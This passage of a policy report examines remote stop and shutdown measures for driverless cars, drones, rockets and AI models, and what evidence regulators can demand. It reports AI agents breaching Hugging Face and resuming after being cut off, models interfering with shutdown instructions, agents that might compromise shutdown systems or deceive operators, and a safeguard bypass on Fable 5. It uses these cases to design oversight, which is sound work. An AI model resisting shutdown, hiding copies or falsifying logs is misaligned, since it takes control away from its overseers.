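| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and learns that both companies have been dealing with the same incident. |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly names its models as the source. |

The date Hugging Face detected the attack is the least certain. Tom's Hardware reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to Saturday, July 11. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, puts the detection "earlier this week", which means Sunday at the earliest.

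Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the activity first, largely by using AI of its own. It could stop the activity on its own servers but could not stop the models themselves. According to Willison's timeline, agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems until July 19, six days after Hugging Face had dealt with its part of the problem. OpenAI's security team did discover the activity internally, as the company says, but too late to protect Hugging Face.

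A shutdown law would have made little difference that week. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but did not know whose models were involved. An official with the power to order a shutdown would not have known which company to order. The bill's reporting duty wouldn't have helped either, because a company has 15 days to report after it becomes aware of an incident, which for OpenAI was apparently July 19 at the earliest.

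On July 4, OpenAI noticed a problem and cut off the agents' access. It could reasonably have thought the matter closed, but agents were active again within four days. Someone has to keep watching after a stop, especially if the company has blocked one means of access and left the agents themselves running.

### What a stop can damage

A stopped self-driving car mainly harms people nearby. In Austin, for example, a Waymo car held up an ambulance crew, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). When a developer stops an AI model, the harm falls mainly on people who have built their work around it.

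Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June, three days after it went on sale. The State of AI reported that tasks already under way began to fail, while new requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with little notice to users. In *Total Recall*, the research firm Forrester thought businesses were unlikely to have suffered much, since most had not yet built the model into their products. The shutdown is therefore poor evidence of what would happen with a model that companies had relied on for a year.

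Switching to an older model keeps a service running, but it has risks. A customer may have tested its software only with the newer model. If the older one makes more mistakes when reading insurance claims, for example, and nobody tells the customer about the switch, staff may trust the results as much as before, whereas they would be more likely to notice an error message. The developer should therefore tell customers when it substitutes a model, and let those with sensitive work choose to receive an error message instead.

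An older version may also have the same fault. The June order followed a report that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed to find software vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 and several other less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. If that ability was dangerous, moving customers to Opus 4.8 did not remove the danger. Anthropic maintains that it was harmless, in which case the government stopped Fable 5 for little benefit. A developer therefore has to check a fallback model for the specific problem before relying on it, which is hard to do within minutes.

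The order also took Mythos 5 away from a small group of organizations that Anthropic had given it to for defensive cybersecurity work. They lost access on June 12, and the first of them regained it only after the government approved this on June 26. Two weeks is a long time for a security team to be without its best tool, particularly if attackers are still using other models.

### Misuse of the stop command

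An attacker who can send a stop command to a whole fleet of cars can halt a city's traffic without steering any of them. Companies therefore have to protect the stop command as carefully as the commands that make a machine move.

California officials can issue area orders by telephone, so a caller could clear a neighborhood of driverless cars by pretending to be a fire captain. The company could check by calling back a number it has registered for the fire department. But that uses up some of the two minutes it has to instruct its fleet, and an overloaded dispatch center may not pick up. Giving each agency its own code would be faster, but it would only work if people didn't share the codes.

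A hosted model might also interfere with the stop command itself. Colgan and colleagues warn that an agent might compromise the computer systems used to shut it down, or persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would give the order. In experiments, some models have interfered with shutdown instructions. The stop command should therefore work without the model's cooperation and run on systems that the developer's own AI agents can't change. Keeping agents out of those systems takes discipline at a company where they maintain much of the software, because each exception would save someone time.

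A company could limit the damage from a false command by dividing its stop command by city or data center, so that one stolen password doesn't halt everything, and by requiring more approvals to restart than to stop. The extra approvals suit a model that has begun to misbehave, since a hasty restart could be worse than a long outage, but they suit cars less well because a stopped car may need to move within seconds.

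Under the U.S. House bill, freedom of information laws would not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit. This would keep the details of a shutdown system from attackers, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding out whether the system had ever worked. The government could publish any test results without publishing the design.

### One switch or several measures

The strongest practical argument for graduated measures is how the June episode ended. Anthropic trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks risky ones, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, but it let everybody else use the model again. If a similar restriction had been ready on June 12, and the order had allowed it, stopping access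 for all customers might have been unnecessary.

It was not ready, however, and Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 days. Part of that time was spent reviewing the evidence with the government, so the delay does not show how long the technical work took. A narrow measure has to suit the problem, so a company can prepare one in advance only for problems it expects, while a full stop also works on problems it did not expect.

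A single shutdown switch is also easier to test than a set of different measures. A developer with five measures on four platforms has 20 combinations that could break, and the rarely used ones probably will. Staff need time to choose between measures, too. If they try four milder ones first and spend ten minutes checking each, the full shutdown starts after 40 minutes. Colgan and colleagues list slow agreement as one reason a shutdown may fail, and more options give people more to disagree about.

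Deciding in advance which measure to use for each kind of event removes much of that delay. Anthropic has proposed something like this for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. It would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it supports, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. The company would begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. That confirmation still takes time, and the scale doesn't cover a model that misbehaves without being jailbroken.

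A developer could also impose a restriction that takes effect within seconds and set a timer for a stronger one. For example, it might cut an agent's access to outside systems at once, then shut the model down after 30 minutes unless a named engineer confirmed that the danger had passed. That way, the model would not keep running just because the engineer was asleep or unsure. For a fleet of cars, the timer should end with the cars parked off the road, because stopping them all where they were would be a bad idea.

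## What regulators check before they grant permission

Officials who approve driverless cars and drones rely heavily on companies' own written descriptions of safeguards such as a trained night shift, a backup data link and a reliable stop command. The US rules for rocket launches are stricter. If a rocket could endanger enough people, the company has to show that the system for ending the flight would work at least 999 times in 1,000.

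### Five kinds of evidence

An applicant can offer evidence ranging from a signature to an outside assessment. The table shows which of the four questions about remote intervention each kind can answer.

| Evidence | Does the ability exist? | Is someone on duty? | Does help arrive in time? | Does the command have the intended effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | The company vouches for it | No | No | No |
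| Written description | Yes, as a design | Only as a staffing plan | Only as a target | No |
| Test records | Yes | For the shifts tested | Yes, in the conditions tested | Yes, in the conditions tested |
| Demonstration before the regulator | Yes | Yes, if unannounced | Yes, on that occasion | Yes, on that occasion |
| Independent assessment | Yes | Yes, from rosters and logs | Yes, if the assessor sees the logs | Yes, if the assessor can run tests |

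In California, someone with authority to bind the company must sign the list of its test vehicles under penalty of perjury, according to California DMV's *Express Terms*, the January 2026 draft of the current rules. Such a signature discourages lying but does little to prevent overly optimistic estimates. A manager who sincerely believes that 12 assistants are enough commits no perjury if they turn out to be too few.

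A written description at least lets the regulator look for flaws. For example, if a company's main link and its backup use the same mobile network, a careful reader will notice that one failure could cut off both.

Test records show what happened under conditions the company chose. California requires a company to complete test miles before it can deploy, but a mileage total doesn't include how often the cars requested help or how long they waited for it. A company could complete its 50,000 driverless miles with one assistant watching each car, then launch with one for every 40 cars.

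A regulator can find out within a minute whether anyone is on duty by calling the emergency line at 3 a.m. A demonstration arranged weeks ahead mostly shows that the company can staff its control room when it expects a visit. California's rules mention demonstrations by manufacturers, but as evidence the department may use to decide whether a vehicle is automated enough to need a permit.

The order in the table is approximate. An independent assessor who only reads the company's description does little more than the regulator could. A complete log of last year's requests is better evidence of waiting times than one staged demonstration.

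### California's safety case

California's main evidence about remote help is the safety case. For driverless testing and deployment, the January draft requires the description of the safety case to cover:

- what triggers remote assistance, the criteria for starting it, and response times;
- what information the assistant receives, such as camera images and the car's speed, and how this helps the assistant understand the scene;
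- the communications equipment, including the average and maximum delays between car and assistant, and how the company tested that its operations can cope with those delays;
- how the company trains its remote staff.

This list is sensible, and a company that had never thought about remote help would struggle to complete it. But the average and maximum delays cover only the data link and not the time a person takes to answer.

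The response times are meant to fill that gap, but the draft calls for them only as part of a "broad summary" and doesn't specify whether the company should give an average, a maximum or a figure for its busiest hour. So the department asks for the worst case of the shorter delay but lets the company choose how to report the longer one, which caused most of the trouble in San Francisco.

The company must also explain how it tests its incident response plans. The draft's examples are simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an emergency. A dry run with several hundred simulated requests could show how long a queue of waiting cars would grow. A tabletop exercise couldn't, though it can reveal problems such as nobody having the fire department's number. A company that ran only tabletop exercises would still have a test to describe in this part of its safety case.

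The draft lists expected fleet size only as something the description "may include". The department needs that number to judge the rest of the description, because a response time measured with 50 cars is weak evidence of the response time for a fleet of 2,000.

### Why the department doesn't collect all the evidence

A company has to explain how its evidence supports its safety case, but it doesn't have to hand over all of it. The California DMV explains in its final statement of reasons that the full evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous". It adds that there is no overarching safety standard for automated driving, so instead of prescribing one, it wants companies to set out which standards and methods they used.

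The California DMV had also planned to require a description of a "completed" safety case, and the word still appears in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* from December 2025. The department later dropped the word because companies keep revising their safety cases. That is realistic, but it may make it harder to refuse an applicant that has not finished testing remote help.

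Regulators have good reason not to review most of the evidence themselves, because there is too much of it. A company may have billions of simulated miles and years of sensor recordings, which a state licensing department couldn't usefully read. If it tried, applications would take years, and the staff would probably still rely on the company's summary.

A summary lets the department check whether the argument is logical, but not whether its facts are true. The company decides which tests to mention, so if it ran three surge exercises and the queue became unmanageable in two, the department might read only about the third. The department also can't recalculate response times to see whether the company left out requests that the car withdrew after waiting too long.

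The records that matter most for remote help are quite small. If a company logged four timestamps for each request (when the car requested help, when an assistant opened the request, when the assistant answered and when the car moved), a hundred thousand requests would fit in a file that an ordinary office computer can open. The department could ask for only that file, then pick 50 requests at random and look at the images the assistants saw. Its reason for not collecting all the evidence therefore doesn't apply to these records.

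Companies already submit some operating data when they apply, so the request log would be a small addition.

### How Europe and the drone rules match proof to risk

SORA, the risk assessment that most European operators use for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, distinguishes how much a safety measure reduces the risk, which it calls integrity, from how well the operator has proved that reduction, which it calls assurance. California's safety case combines the two.

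| Level of assurance | What the operator has to provide |
|---|---|
| Low | A declaration that the measure achieves what it should |
| Medium | Supporting evidence, such as test results or proof of experience |
| High | Acceptance by a competent third party |

A measure's overall rating, called its robustness, is the lower of the two levels. An excellent emergency procedure therefore rates low if the operator has only declared that it works well. The operator can't make up for weak proof by promising more, which is tempting when a company describes a control room. Under a similar rule in California, a company would get little credit for a well-designed remote service until it had tested it.

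The required proof grows with the danger of the flight. A declaration is often enough for a small drone over farmland, which leaves the authority more time for flights over towns. At medium assurance, an operator has to prove its emergency procedures with flight tests or a simulation it has shown to be valid. A weakness is that the risk levels describe one operation at a time, so they don't rise much when an operator goes from one drone to 50, although the person supervising them has a much harder job.

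In Germany, one authority approves the vehicle and another approves the area where it will operate. The manufacturer gives the federal motor transport authority a risk assessment, a description of the system and a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the legal requirements. It must also demonstrate that the radio connection is secure enough. The federal authority is well placed to judge whether a technical supervisor's command would reach the car, and the local authority can ask who will be on duty and what happens if half the city loses power. However, each authority could wrongly assume that the other has checked the control room.

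The proposed Part 108 would rely more on declarations. A drone's manufacturer would declare that its design meets technical standards the FAA has accepted, and the FAA would decide whether to accept the declaration. The FAA would also review permits less closely than certificates, which resembles SORA's approach.

The manufacturer's limit on drones per coordinator needs stronger proof than most of the design because it depends on what people can handle. A manufacturer can measure battery life on a test bench, but to find out whether someone can cope with 25 drones in a storm, it has to test ordinary coordinators with 25 simulated drones in a simulated storm.

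### A number for a rocket's off switch

A rocket that veers off course can reach a town within minutes, so many rockets carry a system that can end the flight, for example by shutting down the engines or blowing the vehicle apart. A safety officer on the ground or a computer on board may trigger it. FAA (2026) announced in March that all US commercial launch licensing would now come under one set of rules, Part 450.

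For the most dangerous flights, section 450.145 of those rules requires a "design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence". FAA (2020) applies this standard separately to equipment on the rocket and to any equipment elsewhere, such as a transmitter on the ground. If both must work and each just meets the standard, the whole system works about 998 times in 1,000.

The required proof depends on how many people a failure could hurt. FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft guide for applicants, applies the full standard if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 expected casualties, an average that includes cases where debris hits nobody. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a reliability of 0.900 is enough. Below 0.001, the company doesn't need such a system.

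The company works out the reliability from the design and from tests of individual parts, because measuring it directly would mean launching and destroying thousands of rockets. An earlier version of the rule (FAA, 2011) required a statistically valid model that accurately represents the system. The draft guide treats the lower standard of 0.900 as met if the company follows design rules, tests every component thoroughly and checks the entire system before flight. The accuracy of the reliability figure therefore depends on the model used to derive it.

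The FAA requires applicants to submit much more than California does. They must provide a diagram of the whole system, including the equipment used to decide whether to end the flight, as well as test plans and the detailed analyses needed to calculate the system's reliability.

Test conditions matter as much as the reliability figure. For safety-critical systems outside the 0.999 standard, the FAA's *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation* requires companies to show that the equipment works in conditions beyond those they expect. Under the draft guide, a company must also count a system's reliability as zero if the system can't survive the conditions in which it may have to act. By the same logic, a control room that loses power along with the traffic signals has zero reliability in a blackout.

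Under the draft guide, failing to end a flight that should end and ending one that was going well both count as failures. Rules for cars and AI models concentrate on failures to stop, although an unnecessary stop can block a road or take a hospital's software offline.

In practice, companies adapt two technical standards that government launch sites use, according to SpARC, a committee that advises the FAA on launch licensing. Safety staff at the launch site review the changes, and then the FAA does too. SpARC says the two reviewers sometimes make conflicting comments and the second review adds long delays, so it wants the FAA to accept the launch site's decision. That seems reasonable where the site's staff are experienced and don't work for the launch company, since they already provide the independent assessment that most driverless car permits lack.

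The 0.999 figure covers only equipment, not whether a safety officer would make the right decision. Other sections of Part 450 cover people, requiring the company to name who may give an abort command, give them direct access to live safety data, and set rules for their training and rest. A car company could likewise treat the command link as equipment with a measurable reliability and its assistants as a separate problem.

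### How many successful trials are enough

Suppose a regulator wants to test a stop command directly by trying it again and again. Let R be the reliability the company has to show, and C the confidence the regulator wants. If the command works with probability R each time, the chance that it works n times in a row is Rⁿ. The regulator wants this chance to be no more than 1 − C, so that a command less reliable than R would rarely pass by luck:

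$$R^n \le 1-C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

With 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is −2.996. For a reliability of 0.999, ln(R) is −0.0010005. Dividing the first by the second gives 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995 trials.

| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure | Time needed at one trial a week |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | Almost 7 months |
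| 95% | 59 | Just over a year |
| 99% | 299 | Almost 6 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | More than 57 years |

If the test allows one failure, the company needs considerably more trials: 93 to show 95% reliability and about 4,740 to show 99.9%.

By the same formula, a regulator who has seen one successful test can be 95% confident only that the command works more than 5% of the time. Even ten successes in a row are weak evidence, because a command that fails one time in ten would pass all ten tests about 35% of the time.

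A regulator can use the same calculation to check records. If it picks 59 answers at random from the assistants' log and all are correct, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the answers in the log are right. A check of that size would expose a badly trained team. To show with the same confidence that assistants make fewer than one mistake in 10,000 answers, the regulator would need to check almost 30,000 answers and find no mistakes.

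All these numbers depend on several assumptions:

- Each trial is independent of the others.
- The conditions match those in which people will need the command.
- The system stays the same throughout.
- The company decides beforehand what counts as success, and reports every trial.

Real fleets often break the first assumption. Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut shared a cause, so they are closer to one trial than to 1,593 as evidence about blackouts. Similarly, a thousand quick answers on a quiet day provide very little evidence about a storm. The third assumption is hard to meet for any company that updates its software every few weeks. Strictly, the company should restart its count after each update that could affect the stop command.

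Rehearsals tend to make a system look better than it is. Staff know something is about to happen, so they are watching the right screen, and managers put experienced people on the shift. In the Newcastle study, remote drivers responded much faster when they had been watching the truck than when they had been reading. A rehearsal measures something close to the faster response, but responses on an ordinary night shift may be closer to the slower one.

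A rehearsal also usually leaves everything else working. In a real emergency, the event that makes help necessary may also damage the means of providing it, as it probably did in Wuhan. To get a realistic result, a company has to switch off part of its own network during the exercise without telling the assistants when.

### Whether remote help should have to prove itself first

Ben Green (2021) argues that governments should stop assuming that human oversight works. Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms that governments use, for example when officials use a computer's risk score to make decisions. The evidence suggested that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They may follow an algorithm's bad recommendations and override its good ones.

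Green argues that requiring oversight can do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable when a person is supposedly checking it and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. Green would therefore presume that oversight is ineffective until shown otherwise. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and provide empirical evidence for the kind of oversight it proposes. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after a democratic process approved it. Monitoring would continue after adoption.

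Remote intervention differs from the cases Green studied. Someone who presses a stop button doesn't have to judge whether an algorithm has assessed a defendant fairly, and engineers can test whether the button works. Green's argument fits remote assistants better, because they make judgments, such as whether the school bus in Austin had active signals. It is fair to ask a company to show how often its assistants answer such questions correctly before it relies on them for safety.

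Nobody can fully test a response to rare emergencies. A city can't cut its own power 59 times to let a taxi company practice, and a regulator that required such testing would never approve anything. SpARC makes a related point about new rockets, proposing that the FAA require less documentation for early test flights if the public is safe in other ways. It cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that predictions of risk for new, complex systems are very uncertain without real-world experience.

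The reply is right about complete proof, but Green asks only for empirical evidence. A company can't create a real earthquake, but it can send 800 simulated requests to its assistants at once and time the answers, or disconnect one of its centers on a quiet night. For rockets, the FAA similarly accepts component tests and a model in place of thousands of explosions.

The regulator can also limit permission to what the company has tested. A company that has shown its staff can handle a surge from 300 cars could start with 300 and add more after a larger test. This slows the company somewhat, but it produces real-world experience that early testing can't provide.

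When an emergency cannot be tested even in parts, the regulator should give the company little credit for remote help and ask whether the machine would be safe without it. Otherwise a company could use the difficulty of testing to justify relying on an untested safeguard.

### What a shutdown demonstration would have to show

California's 2026 recommendations call for developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The strength of that evidence would depend on what the developer stopped, how busy the system was and who was watching.

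A useful demonstration of the shutdown command would have to include every data center and cloud platform that runs the model, or at least a test copy on each. Stopping a spare copy on a few servers would prove that the command can work, but not that it reaches every copy. The demonstration should also include an agent in the middle of a long task, so that the regulator can see whether programs the agent started keep running afterwards.

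The best time to run these trials is before release, when no hospital depends on the new model and the developer can stop it as often as it likes. If each trial takes ten minutes, 59 of them take about ten hours. Because the model has no real users yet, the developer has to simulate the traffic. It should simulate the busiest hour it expects, with thousands of unfinished tasks, since a command may take much longer on busy servers than on an idle one.

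The equivalent of testing a rocket in harsher conditions would be testing the stop command on a model that resists. In a closed test environment, the developer could instruct an agent to hide copies of itself, falsify its logs or persuade the engineer on duty that the shutdown order is a mistake. If the stop command works only when the model cooperates, the developer should follow the FAA's draft guide and count the command's reliability as zero for a rogue model.

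Those 59 trials would still test only the software. Somebody also has to receive the warning, believe it and have permission to act, and the developer can test that only by running unannounced drills on the people on call. At one drill a month, 59 drills would take almost five years, by which time the developer would have replaced the model several times and probably most of the on-call staff. A regulator will therefore know much less about how the staff would respond than about how well the software works.

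Separate figures for the shutdown software and for reaching someone authorized to order a shutdown would show which is the weaker part. If the software works 99.9% of the time and an authorized person can be reached 95% of the time, the whole arrangement works about 95% of the time. Improving the software further would make almost no difference, but authorizing another person to give the order could help a lot. Some drills should also use a forged shutdown order, to test whether staff would obey anyone who sounds official.

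The June 2026 order to Anthropic was a kind of unplanned trial, which is better evidence than a rehearsal. But it was a single trial, on a Friday afternoon, with a written order and a model that didn't resist. It provides little evidence about how well the company would respond at 3 a.m. on a Sunday to an agent that was attacking other companies' computers.

An official who watches a demonstration in the developer's office will probably see a dashboard that the developer built. The dashboard can show that every listed copy has stopped, but it can't show a copy that the developer forgot to list. The official could check from outside by running test accounts on every platform and noting when each one stops getting answers. Cloud companies could also confirm from their own usage records that the servers went idle. An assessor would have to inspect the developer's own systems to find a copy that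 the developer uses only internally.

An independent assessor with that kind of access would be the best observer, provided the developer doesn't choose the date. The assessor could also choose the scenario, so that staff would have to work out which measure to use. If the assessor couldn't choose, the demonstration would mainly test how well the developer had rehearsed.

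## How regulators check in operation and what they do about failures

Once a driverless car company has its permit, California's DMV relies mainly on the company's own reports to learn how the remote service is working. These cover stuck cars, system failures and miles driven, but the company doesn't have to report how many remote assistants were on duty or how long cars waited for an answer. Other checks depend less on what the company reports.

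| Tool | Who produces the data | What it can show about remote help | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic reports | The company | How often cars got stuck, and for how long | The company decides which stops meet the definition |
| Crash reports | The company | What happened just before a crash | They miss bad or slow answers that cause no crash |
| Police notices | An officer | A traffic violation that somebody saw | The officer can't see what remote staff told the car |
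| Requests for information | The company, answering the regulator's questions | Rosters and response logs, if the regulator asks for them | The regulator has to know what to ask |
| Live data access | The company's systems | Cars that are standing still now | A lost connection can also cut off the data |
| Inspections | The regulator | Who is in the control room that day | The visit may fall on a quiet shift |
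| Drills | Usually the company | How staff cope with many requests at once | Staff may know the drill is coming |
| Unannounced test calls | A regulator or dispatcher | How quickly somebody answers | Answering a call doesn't move a car |

California relies on the reports, the police notices and its power to ask questions.

### Why California dropped disengagement reports

Until 2026, companies testing in California had to report disengagements every year. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. The yearly data appeared with mileage totals, as in California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), and people used the data to rank companies. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from the campaign group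 Consumer Watchdog, reported that Nuro's cars drove less than 700 miles between interventions, Waymo's nearly 20,000 and Zoox's 60,000.

Such rankings are weak evidence of safety. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even though the cautious instruction is safer. Routes also affect the count, since an hour downtown produces more surprises than an hour in a quiet suburb. Zoox's cars scored three times as well as Waymo's on this measure while Waymo was providing more than a million driverless trips a month in the state.

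The California DMV concluded that its earlier reports of driver takeovers "did not provide meaningful safety insights", because they included routine and precautionary ones. Companies had also complained about the work involved. The new reports count only cases in which a driver took over because a malfunction or degraded performance kept the automated system from driving reliably. A company testing with drivers files them monthly and gives the time, place and cause of each failure. It must include a failure even if its simulations predict that nothing bad would have happened.

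The new measure removes a lot of noise but gives the company more discretion. If a test driver brakes because the software has not noticed a cyclist, the company might decide that nothing malfunctioned and leave the event out, whereas the old report would have included it. The department can demand sensor data about a failure only if it knows the failure happened.

Neither measure reveals much about remote assistance. A car stays in autonomous mode while a remote assistant responds to its request for help, so the old reports did not count these requests. The new reports depend on someone in the driver's seat taking over. They list "loss of communication" as a possible cause, so they may expose a weak data link during testing, but not in a driverless taxi, which has nobody on board to take over.

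### What an immobilization count can show

The DMV created a separate report for driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane until somebody retrieves or drives them. Companies file it monthly during driverless testing and quarterly after deployment. California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* has a row for each stop, with these details:

- when and where the car stopped, and the speed limit there;
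- how many minutes passed before a person drove it;
- whether the automated system or remote assistance tried to move it first;
- what finally moved it, such as a remote driver, a firefighter or a tow truck;
- whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stood on rail tracks;
- whether another of the company's cars was stuck within 50 meters.

This is an improvement for a department that used to learn about stranded cars from the news. It can now find the intersections where cars repeatedly get stuck and see how often stranded cars obstruct ambulances. Companies also report their miles, so the department can tell whether stops are increasing faster than miles driven.

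The count is much less informative about remote staff. If a row shows a 40-minute stop, the car may have waited 39 minutes for an assistant, or an assistant may have answered in ten seconds and sent a crew that spent 39 minutes in traffic. The template has no column for when the car requested help, when somebody answered or how many people were on duty.

The report would also have missed most of Waymo's long stops during the San Francisco power cut. An official reading the remaining entries would have noticed that service went badly that evening, but could not have seen the queue of unanswered requests that contributed to the problem.

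A company can even lower its count by helping its cars more slowly. It has to report a stop if it sends someone to fetch the car after five minutes, but it may not have to if it leaves the car in the lane for half an hour until a remote assistant frees it. The template is somewhat confusing on this point because it lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways a stop can end, although the definition seems to exclude such stops. Two companies with the same performance could read it differently and report very different numbers.

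The question about nearby cars would also miss stoppages that are spread out. Fifty cars stuck at 50 intersections, each several hundred meters from the next, would strain the control room as much as 50 cars on one street, but none of the rows would record another car nearby. The department would have to find the pattern by comparing times and coordinates.

The first quarterly reports cover July to September 2026 at the earliest, and the DMV does not appear to have published any figures from them. If the reports had two more columns, for the time of each request and the time it was answered, the DMV could tell whether a delay was caused by a remote assistant or a tow truck.

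### Crashes, police notices and questions

Before 2026, a company with a deployment permit did not have to send crash reports to the DMV. The California State Assembly says the DMV received crash data anyway, but The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found serious cases missing from Waymo's DMV reports. One was a six-car pileup in January 2025 that killed a man and his dog. The site could not establish whether Waymo's cars were at fault in the cases it found.

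Companies with any type of permit must now give the DMV the full crash report they send to the federal regulator. They must also keep the car's sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision for three years. The rule on sensor data does not mention what a remote assistant saw or answered, which investigators would need to know if bad advice had contributed to the crash.

Many failures of remote help cause no crash. In Austin, a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, but the car hit nobody and did not get stuck. In California, neither a crash report nor an immobilization report would have covered the incident.

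Since July 1, 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer requests a priority review. After a traffic stop, the rules don't require the officer to send the DMV a copy, so the department may have to rely on the company to report the notice. The rules don't specify a penalty for receiving one.

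The California DMV's strongest tool for examining remote staff is probably its power to question companies. It can send a company a preliminary notice after a credible report from another agency, the public or an online platform. It can also make a fuller request for information and ask the company to identify every incident of the same type. Under its testing rules, a company must respond in good faith within a reasonable time, and failure to respond is a ground for suspension.

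After another blackout, the department could use these powers to ask for the staff roster, the log of requests and the longest waits. But the rules tie both powers to incidents, so they don't clearly let the department check staffing on an ordinary day, when a shortage would still be easy to fix. A company can also mark information as confidential and give the public a redacted version. Waymo has already called its ratio of remote staff to cars confidential, so outsiders may never see the most useful answers.

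### Stored data, live data and inspections

Section 1g of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the keeper of an autonomous vehicle to store data when the technical supervisor intervenes and after accidents, near misses and malfunctions. The data include the times when the supervisor approved maneuvers, the delay on the connection and the commands sent to the vehicle from outside. The federal motor transport authority can collect these records to check that the vehicle is operating safely.

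With such data, an official could probably work out how long a car had waited for its supervisor, which California's template does not show. The official would still need a roster to find out how many other cars were waiting for the same person.

Live data would let a regulator notice trouble as it happens. China's 2021 national rules for road tests require automated cars to transmit their position and control mode in real time, and some cities collect such data on government platforms. A regulator watching this data would probably notice a hundred stopped taxis. But if the taxis in Wuhan lost their connection, their data may have stopped too, in which case a regulator would have to treat a sudden loss of data from many cars as an alarm.

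Some regulators can also inspect in person. Japan's Road Traffic Act lets the public safety commission demand reports from a permit holder and send police officers to inspect its premises. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides powers to demand information and search premises, and makes it a crime for a licensed operator to withhold safety information or give false information about safety. The UK's licensing system is not yet running, so nobody knows how often officials will use these powers.

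Part 107 already requires a drone's remote pilot to let the FAA test or inspect the aircraft and the people operating it. An inspector could ask a pilot to show how to end a flight. That is a useful check for one pilot with one drone, but it wouldn't show whether a coordinator could handle 25 at once.

### Test calls and drills

These powers are not evidence that officials time responses. It is unclear whether any vehicle or drone regulator tests remote staff without warning. The enforcement sections of California's rules do not provide for unannounced tests. Instead, the company certifies that its staff answer emergency officials within 30 seconds.

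A test would cost very little. A dispatcher could call the operator's line at a random hour, time how long the operator took to answer, and ask where a particular car was and whether it could move. The dispatcher would end the call at once if the operator had a real emergency waiting.

If a company misses the 30-second limit on one call in ten, monthly test calls have a 72% chance of catching at least one late answer in a year, and weekly calls have a more than 99% chance. A local agency could send the results to the DMV, which could use its power to ask questions. The DMV would need hardly any new staff.

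Random calls rarely reveal problems that occur only under pressure. Suppose a company's line works well except during two emergencies a year, each lasting four hours. If a regulator makes 52 random calls a year, the chance that any of them falls within those eight hours is only about 5%, so the regulator needs a drill to find the weakness.

California requires a company to describe how it tests its plans for incidents, but the California DMV reporting rules don't ask for the results of later drills. Unlike a new applicant, an operating company has records of real emergencies that it could use in these drills. It could replay the requests its cars made during a blackout, at the same pace and with the same camera images, and time how quickly its current staff answered. Repeating the drill each year, with the number of requests scaled to the size of the fleet, would show whether staffing had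 kept up.

### The Cruise suspension

The best-known case in which relying on an operator's account failed a regulator involves Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

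Engineers hired to investigate found that the car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over. This second movement was a fallback, and it made the injuries worse. A person there would have known not to move the car, but remote staff had almost no time to understand the scene.

The next day, Cruise showed DMV officials a video. According to the department, the footage ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention the dragging. The department learned about the second movement from another government agency and received the longer video on October 13.

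Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm it hired concluded in January 2024 that employees had meant to show all of it, but connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the end. Employees who knew about the dragging had not pointed it out. The California State Assembly mentions claims that Cruise paused the video before the dragging.

On October 24, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a driver on board, but it never regained permission to operate without one. General Motors later stopped funding the taxi service. In 2024, Cruise admitted giving a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

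The case shows that officials can watch genuine footage and still miss the most important fact. The DMV needed a copy of the video but had only watched it, and this weakness in its checking is much the same whether the video ended early because of a bad connection or a deliberate choice. The department discovered the problem because another agency had more information.

One case can't show how often companies mislead regulators, but slow remote help would be easier to hide than what happened to the pedestrian. If a car waits ten minutes for an answer and then drives away, there may be no victim, no witness who knows why it waited and no second agency with a different account, so the only record is in the company's own log.

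California's current DMV deployment rules let the department act immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. With 30 days' notice, it can also suspend a permit over incorrect or misleading information in any submission. These penalties make lying riskier, but the department still has to detect the lie. Requiring companies to hand over complete recordings and logs, in a form that officials can keep, would help more than the penalties do.

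### Limits short of suspension

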